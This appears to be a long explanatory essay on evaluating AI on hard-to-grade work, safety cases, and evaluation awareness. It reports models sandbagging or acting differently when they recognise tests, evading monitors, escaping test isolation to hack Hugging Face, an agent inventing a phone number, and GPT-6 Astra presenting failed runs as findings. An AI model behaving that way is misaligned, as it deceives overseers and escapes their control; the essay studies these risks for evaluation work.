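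Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" also can't show how fast models are improving, because a move from one to the other has no doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks that no program can grade.

The philosophy task has a different weakness. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September test of Opus 5.5, and any such dataset needs somebody's ratings as its answer key. If a model noticed a flaw that all the raters had missed, it would lose marks for a correct answer. This probably matters little while models are worse at philosophy than people, but it would matter a great deal if they became better than the raters.

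OpenAI estimates that, in real work, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by type of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds some broader categories to the company's headline examples.

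| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Communication is nearer the top of this table and code nearer the bottom, even though a program can check code. One reason may be that the tasks differ in difficulty. Another may be that people are more forgiving of a passable message than of code that has to run without errors on thousands of chips. If they are, some of the high rates on work that a program can't check reflect a lower standard.

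OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers give their agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People learn what an agent is good at and give it more of that. They may also start giving it harder tasks, which would lower the success rate. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

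The company also asked its researchers where their ideas had come from, which is very hard to check. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was their own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These answers are weak evidence because they are recollections about who deserves credit, but stronger evidence about the origin of an idea is hard to imagine.

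### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software allows the most direct comparison, because a program and a person can grade the same piece of work. METR reported in August 2025 that models often write code that scores well but isn't ready for use, because of problems with test coverage, formatting and code quality. METR thinks this helps explain why AI tools have raised programmers' productivity less than benchmark scores led people to expect. Maintainers also rejected half the passing changes on SWE-bench, which is consistent with METR's finding.

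A stricter standard can change a model's time horizon more than its score. Suppose a model's code passes the tests 90% of the time on short tasks and less often on long ones, and maintainers accept half of the code that passes. The model then produces acceptable code at most 45% of the time. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That horizon might be many hours when measured by the tests, but it doesn't exist under the maintainers' standard because the model's success rate is below 50% at every task length.

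A yes-or-no verdict from maintainers makes the gap between code that passes tests and code they would accept look larger than it is in practice. Maintainers often send human code back too, and a missing test or an odd format may take minutes to fix. The useful measure is how much work is left after the model finishes, which neither a test result nor a yes-or-no verdict shows.

For some tasks, nearly all of the work remains after a model has attempted them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of the group's researchers tried to get Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article. The researcher supplied the topic and the data, then gave two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The model fixed some problems and introduced others. The result was readable, but it had so many small faults that the researcher preferred to start from scratch.

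Work can also be correct and acceptable without being very good. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model in NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train it as fast as possible. Measured by training time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, while apparent gains by two older models turned out to be noise. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. Training time doesn't measure originality, which only someone who knew the project's history could judge.

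### Whole jobs

The choice of tasks can matter more than who grades them. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after release, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. The effect on the economy nevertheless remained muted.

Opus 4.6 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People at the Center for AI Safety judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. Opus 4.6 met that standard on 4.17% of the projects, the record at the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

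Both benchmarks rely on expert judgement, so their graders can't explain most of the difference. Freelance projects often require a model to operate specialist software and produce several files that fit together. GDPval's tasks are cleaner and more self-contained, so the benchmark may be a fair test of those tasks but still a poor guide to how well models would do the jobs behind them.

Progress on the freelance projects has still been fast. The top score rose from 2.5% when the index began to 16.1%, set by Claude Fable 5, about eight months later. The Center for AI Safety could grade only 218 of that model's projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

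In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Epoch AI's Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models five categories of task that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against the written standards they would apply to an employee. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed this work.

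*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. The two new leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

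The most useful result here is the 17-point difference between two models that benchmarks rate about equal. The index would not have helped an employer with work similar to Epoch's choose between them. However, one small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and Epoch's staff may share tastes that suit one model.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap grows each month. Naam uses figures on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.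 Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

Part of the gap depends on whose time is measured. METR times capable newcomers to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its systems, 16 minutes of their time could equal up to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The gap at OpenAI could then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

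The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check, using the type of curve that METR fits to its own tasks. For each month, the curve runs through the success rates for the two bands of task length, which are placed at their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
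| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon more than doubled. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a benchmark horizon would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. The horizon on real work grew more slowly than that on both measures, but the gap was much smaller at 50%. Two points are too few to test whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data, so the calculation is a rough estimate.

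The two horizons can diverge because models fail some real tasks for reasons that have little to do with the tasks' length. If one request in five is too vague for anybody to complete, no model will succeed 80% of the time even on five-minute tasks, however much it improves on long ones. Naam tried to correct for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

Naam's case is therefore strong on models' current level of ability but weaker on the trend. An hour on METR's chart is clearly not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's day at OpenAI, and forecasts that treat them as the same will be wrong. But these figures don't contradict METR's finding that models are also getting better at work that is hard to score. The rise on the Remote Labor Index supports that finding, although the gap between this work and easily scored work could widen even as models improve at both.

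### Expert panels and written rubrics

When no program can grade the work, the obvious grader is a person who does that kind of work. A panel reduces the effect of one grader's mistakes. If each of three experts has an independent 20% chance of a wrong verdict, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. This calculation fails when the experts share a blind spot. All three then make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

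The Remote Labor Index describes a fault that a panel could miss. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model remained flawed. To notice the flaws, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it. Even three experts would have missed them if they had all looked only at the picture.

A rubric lists separate requirements for good work, such as "the chart labels both axes" or "the report explains the failed runs". The grader checks each one and marks it as met or not. Different graders then agree more often, and the results show where a model falls short.

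Hong and colleagues warn that meeting an average of 65% of the requirements doesn't put models 65% of the way to automation, because they may meet the easy requirements first. In their test, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. A manager would have rejected or sent back every output.

Even a model with a very high average score can leave a lot of repair work. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. A person has to find the faults in the other 64% of outputs without knowing in advance which outputs those are. Models can become reliable enough to reduce this work, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that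 step.

A rubric contains only what its writer thought of. This is a modest problem when the writer is better at the job than the model, as Epoch's staff still are. With a stronger model, a rubric can penalise a better approach that its writer didn't foresee, and it omits mistakes that its writer wouldn't recognise.

### AI models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so many testers give the work and the instructions to another model and ask it for a grade. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that OpenAI designed GDPval to be graded by human experts, but that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model.

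The Center for AI Safety tested AI judges on its freelance projects. The judges ranked the models correctly but scored them far too high. Human graders gave GPT-5.5 6.3% and Opus 4.8 8.3%, while the AI judge gave them roughly 18% and 21%. Both AI scores exceed the 16.1% that human graders gave Fable 5, a much better model on this test, so comparing Fable 5's human score with the other models' AI scores would wrongly rank it last.

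The cause was the judge's lack of skill at the work itself. Judging a floor plan or an animation requires operating professional software, which is what current agents do worst, so the judge had the same weakness as the models it was grading. A more capable judge should do better, but it will often come from the same generation as the models testers most want to measure.

Testers could let the AI judge grade everything and have people grade a sample to correct the judge's scores. The sample would have to be large. If the true success rate is 8% and people grade 50 projects, the standard error is almost 4 percentage points, about half the rate. Testers would also need a new correction for each model, since the judge inflated scores by different amounts for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

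Models also tend to favour their own work. In Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better human work. This is more harmful than scoring all work too generously, because it can change the ranking. A judge made by one company might unintentionally favour that company's models. Using judges from several companies would help with that, but not with a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long and confident answers.

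METR's philosophy task in effect directly tests models as judges, since they had to score arguments written by people. The models' results are a reason not to rely on them to grade conceptual work, at least without human checks.

### Debate and other help for weaker judges

Panels, rubrics and AI judges all become less reliable when the judge understands the work less well than the model that did it. Debate is an attempt to solve this by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

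Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

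The judge in that experiment lacked information, not ability. Anybody who had read the story could have answered the questions, and a genuine quotation was often enough to decide the answer. Helping a judge who can see everything but still can't follow it is harder. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

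Debate also depends on one debater knowing about the flaw. Two copies of a model that misunderstands token budgets would not have corrected GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, however long they argued. A debate about the hotel's cancellation policy might raise considerations the owner had missed, but the winner could simply be the side that argued better.

A simpler aid is a model that lists possible errors in the work for a person to check. Testers can measure how well this works by planting errors. If the person and the model together find 18 of 20, the testers can estimate that they miss about one in ten real errors. But people can plant only errors they understand, so the estimate will be too low for work that is beyond them.

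### Letting a model loose on a real project

Another approach is to do without a large set of comparable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations", in which a model attempts one long, messy project in the real world and experts study what it did. People may step in when the model hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's check that its visitor is human.

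In the first trial, an agent was asked to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing code, it had to write a privacy policy, sign the software, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. Apple's reviewers provided an independent verdict, which most benchmarks lack.

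The record of the run showed behavior that a test recording only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to developing the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. It also invented a phone number for the review form.

The success shows that an agent can do this. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about it four weeks before they published, because a flood of automated submissions might follow. But one success in one attempt doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. It rules out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. More attempts would narrow the range, but some of these projects are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at about $20,000.

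Open-world evaluations can't rank two models reliably, because with so few attempts, luck can outweigh the difference between them. These evaluations are also hard to repeat, since the internet changes and an agent asked to publish an app next year might find a description of how this one did it.

Evaluations of work that no program can grade still depend on people who can tell good work from bad. Kapoor and colleagues concede that even automated analysis of a long project's records may miss important behaviour. An invented phone number is easy to recognise once somebody sees it, but a subtle error in a design that only a few specialists understand might go unnoticed in a published record for years.

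## From "it cannot" to "it would not": how claims of safety change

A judgement that a model is safe concerns harm that has not happened, so there is no finished work to inspect, as there is when grading an app or a newsletter article. Developers instead set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for applying this approach to AI and notes that six British industries already use safety cases.

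### The argument from inability

The simplest safety case rests on the model's weakness. Suppose people fear that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The argument runs as follows:

1. To give that help, the model needs a certain ability, such as spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures.
2. If the model had that ability, a fair test would reveal it.
3. The model failed the test.
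4. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and for a while they were easy to defend. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. But every premise becomes harder to defend as models improve.

Testers can't safely ask a model to help build a weapon, so they give it a harmless proxy task and assume that any way of causing the harm would require the same ability. A stronger model may be able to cause the harm without that ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team, the people who play the attackers, to be about as good at devising attacks as real attackers and the model. The red team can plausibly meet this standard while the model plans badly, but not once the model plans better than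 the team does.

A test can miss an ability if it doesn't elicit the model's best performance, which gets harder to do as models gain more from good tools and large budgets. A capable model might also fail on purpose. Clymer and colleagues say the best check is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task. If it still fails, it probably can't do the task, at least by the demonstrated methods. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence because it can only strengthen successes that the model already happens to produce.

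The third premise becomes false as soon as the model passes the test. The argument also assumes that the model will stay as weak as it was when tested, but a better scaffold or further training could make it stronger. A developer can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

### What a pass or a failure proves

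One genuine success proves that a model has the tested ability, but how much a failure proves depends on how likely the test is to reveal that ability. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A failure lowers that chance to 9% if the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, but only to 33% if the test would reveal it half the time.

If a test misses an ability, repeating the test doesn't help much, because whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again. Different tests by different teams are more informative, but they can still miss it.

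When a model succeeds on a proxy task, the claim that it cannot cause the harm loses its support but may still be true. A model that spots every mistake in a written procedure may be of little use to an amateur who can't keep cells alive. Refuting the claim would require the model to succeed at the whole harmful task or a very close simulation of it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told the publication Transformer in early 2025 that arguments that models are safe because they are unable to cause harm would fail over the next year. He was roughly right about automated AI research.

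### Safeguards, propensities and monitoring

Clymer and colleagues compare a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, who is unable to steal it. It may also be safe if the robber is in jail, if the robber doesn't steal, or if a trustworthy head of security vouches that it is safe. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control measures, then on the model's good behaviour, and eventually on the advice of other AI systems.

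A developer that argues from safeguards accepts that the model could do harm and that somebody will try to make it do so. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it. The developer needs evidence that skilled attackers have tried hard to get past these measures and failed. It also has to show that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters.

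A high refusal score can't supply this evidence. If a model refuses 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, an attacker will look for wordings outside the list. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Anthropic has been developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that measures what a successful jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) lets people do, rather than only whether a jailbreak is possible.

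An argument from propensity is a claim that the model would not do the harm even if it could. Supporting it requires evidence of good behaviour in many kinds of situation, including ones where the model would gain from misconduct, and a reason to expect the same behaviour after deployment. An average score covers only the situations that testers thought of, and a single one they missed might be enough for a catastrophe. A model waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could also get a perfect score. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

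When a developer relies on monitoring for safety, the model may still misbehave in use, and someone has to notice and step in. The developer has to know how much of the model's activity the monitor covers, what share of serious misconduct it catches, and whether people can act before the damage is permanent. Staff who read the records a day later can still undo sabotaged code, but they can't recover weights that have been copied outside the company. Testing the monitor on planted examples helps estimate only the share of misconduct it catches, and only if real misconduct resembles the examples. If the monitor is another AI model, the developer also needs a separate argument that the monitor is trustworthy.

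Developers now combine these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that show up across many situations) is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The company considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment has gone unnoticed. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.

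Combining safety arguments helps most when they fail independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden harmful aims and a 10% chance that its monitor would miss a serious attack. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.2%. But a model with harmful aims has a reason to evade the monitor. If the monitor would miss half of that model's attacks, the risk is 1%, five times as high. Testing the monitor on ordinary mistakes would not reveal this difference.

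*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that developers had no well-established methods for supporting safety arguments that don't rest on a model's inability to cause harm, and that they would come to depend on those arguments just as the stakes rose. The case of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how awkward the move away from inability arguments can be.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's safety policy at the time required it to decide whether each new model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If so, stricter precautions would apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the point where they could no longer rule this out on their own. The company then relied mainly on staff members' impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

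The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either had a different or easier standard in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

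METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with using the survey this way. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, which is still high, the survey would have shown perfect agreement that the model was below the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

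Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the stricter level applied. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the result, though METR had no reason to think that the company pressed those people hard. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because of its own experiments on programmers' productivity.

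METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model.

METR also objected to the threshold itself. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, progress could become much faster. A correct finding that the model could not replace a researcher would then leave out much of the danger.

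Anthropic had already seen that such judgements were becoming difficult. With the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model. Each report would cover the risk that the model would undermine the company's work, and the safeguards against that risk. The question had shifted from whether the model could do a researcher's job to whether it would sabotage that work. METR (2026) reviewed the report for Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

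### Hacking tests and a biology laboratory

Computer security reached the same point at about the same time. Armadin, which uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in its clients' systems, concluded by late 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated". Its co-founder David Slater told Axios that its agents had beaten them all within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. Older tests required models to solve isolated puzzles or find flaws that people had already fixed. Newer ones, such as a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026, test whether a model can gain wider control of a system and reach a restricted network.

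Slater, whose company sells security testing and so has an interest in the answer, thinks testers are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. A perfect score on the old benchmarks ruled out one argument for safety, that the models couldn't do the tasks, but it didn't show how dangerous the models were.

In biology, researchers have tried to measure the danger more directly. Models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

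Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials and work out their own procedures. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

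A written test leaves out much of what determines these results. Experts write its questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Two in five participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Some of the gap may therefore exist because participants used the models poorly, and more practice could reduce it.

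The trial was much better evidence about real danger than a set of questions, but it did not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6.

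Newer models had also been released by the time the results came out. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons in software would have grown about 2.6-fold in that period. Nobody knows whether models' help with laboratory work improved at the same rate, and another trial would have the same delay. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the newest models.

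### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Evaluators can get more timely evidence by looking at what a model is already doing inside the company that built it. Outsiders cannot see the strongest models before release or tell how much work staff give them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

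METR had much more access for the November assessment than for earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment for METR, had used only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. This time, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents on research by AI. It also held about 15 interviews, according to extracts thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

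METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

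Staff impressions alone would have given a very different figure. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Individual work can speed up far more than the company's overall progress if other steps hold the company back, and people may also overestimate the benefit. METR could compare these answers with other records, which it couldn't do when it had only the survey on Opus 4.6.

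The result mattered because Anthropic had promised extra precautions once AI made two years of progress possible in one. In August it had estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) sensibly concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since announced that it has crossed the threshold, citing its overall pace and what it expects from future models.

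Readers cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, but not what the evidence showed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could give rivals a roadmap.

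This affects what critics can usefully dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which might have caused a single jump in the scores. Allowing for that, he estimated the speed-up at about 1.4. Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that it could publish. Even if Shlegeris is right, Ord's objection weakens the public evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the private evidence makes up for it.

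METR reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work, although it uses access and computing credits from the companies. The lack of payment gives readers some reason to trust its judgement. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group with the same access would be valuable even if METR is entirely honest.

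### Tests that cause harm

Internal access also matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside has used it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated from the internet escaped during cybersecurity tests. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

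The OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards. Testers have good reason to reduce them, since a refusal would hide what a model can do. But a thorough test of a dangerous ability then removes some of the protection against it. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, developers need a safety case before they start testing, when they know least about the model.

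### Whether caution can go too far

Not everyone accepts that such worries justify slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed. Their position has some support, because no amount of testing can prove that a model is harmless. A government that demanded proof would therefore never allow a release, however useful the model might be in medicine or software.

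Some fears have also been greater than the evidence supported. Experts and skilled forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the biology trial, from 12% to 27%, but it made no detectable difference. METR thought Anthropic's evidence for the safety of Opus 4.6 was inadequate. That did not show the model was dangerous, and months of public use gave no sign of the feared outcome.

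Clymer and colleagues ask developers to show in a safety case that the probability of harm is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1% for a catastrophe over the period of use. This is more sensible than requiring proof that harm is impossible. They also suggest that reviewers hear a "risk case", in which people who think a model is dangerous would also have to present their evidence.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a two-month delay would cost $500 million in lost benefits, and the feared harm would cost $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than half a percentage point. A developer can't use a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" to determine whether the risk is even that large.

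## Models that recognise a test

An argument that a model would not do harm relies on how it behaved in tests, so the argument fails if the model behaves differently elsewhere. One possible reason for a difference is evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so.

In one test, the hotel's software sits beside a file of guests' card numbers that the model has no need to open. The model might notice that every guest has the same postcode and conclude that somebody invented the hotel. Noticing this is an ability. The model may or may not mention it, and may or may not change its behaviour as a result, for example by leaving alone a file that it would otherwise have opened. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can, for example by leaving the leap-day bug in place so that the company underrates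 its programming.

A model may be able to recognise a test, think about it unprompted, change its behaviour because of it, or sandbag. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A model that can tell tests from real work when asked may never think about the difference otherwise, and one that writes "this may be a test" may then carry on exactly as before. A model that behaves better because it suspects a test is not sandbagging, because it isn't hiding any skill.

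### What a pass is worth

Suppose testers start with a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency, such as stealing passwords whenever they would help with a task. Sound models pass the test 99% of the time. Harmful models that don't recognise the test pass 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is harmful after it passes:

P(harmful | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.030 / 0.921 ≈ 3%

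If harmful models recognise the test and also pass 99% of the time, as safe models do, the same calculation gives a 10% chance (0.099/0.990) that a model that passes is harmful, which is no lower than before the test.

More tests help only in the first case, where harmful models don't recognise them. Three independent passes then lower the chance that the model is harmful to about 0.3%. If harmful models always recognise the tests, the chance stays at 10% even after 300 passes. If a harmful model recognises the test half the time, it passes 64.5% of the time, and one pass lowers the chance to about 7%. The testers see the same pass in every case, so they have to find out separately how well the model can recognise a test.

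### How well models can tell

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured whether models recognised a test separately from whether they mentioned recognising it. The study tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated this setting by playing the user and making up the computer's responses. For comparison, the team had records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They also ran summaries of those real tasks through the simulation so that both settings covered the same kind of work.

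Researchers showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage scenarios, the models could still identify the test. The researchers had removed most of the clues in the simulated environment, such as suspiciously convenient tools, but the models' explanations often pointed to the high stakes and sensitive subject of the task itself.

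A test may still be useful if a sensitive task makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same sensitive tasks come up in real use, the model will suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test will be representative. But companies probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes jobs in which sabotage would matter most, so for now a model given one has good reason to suspect a test.

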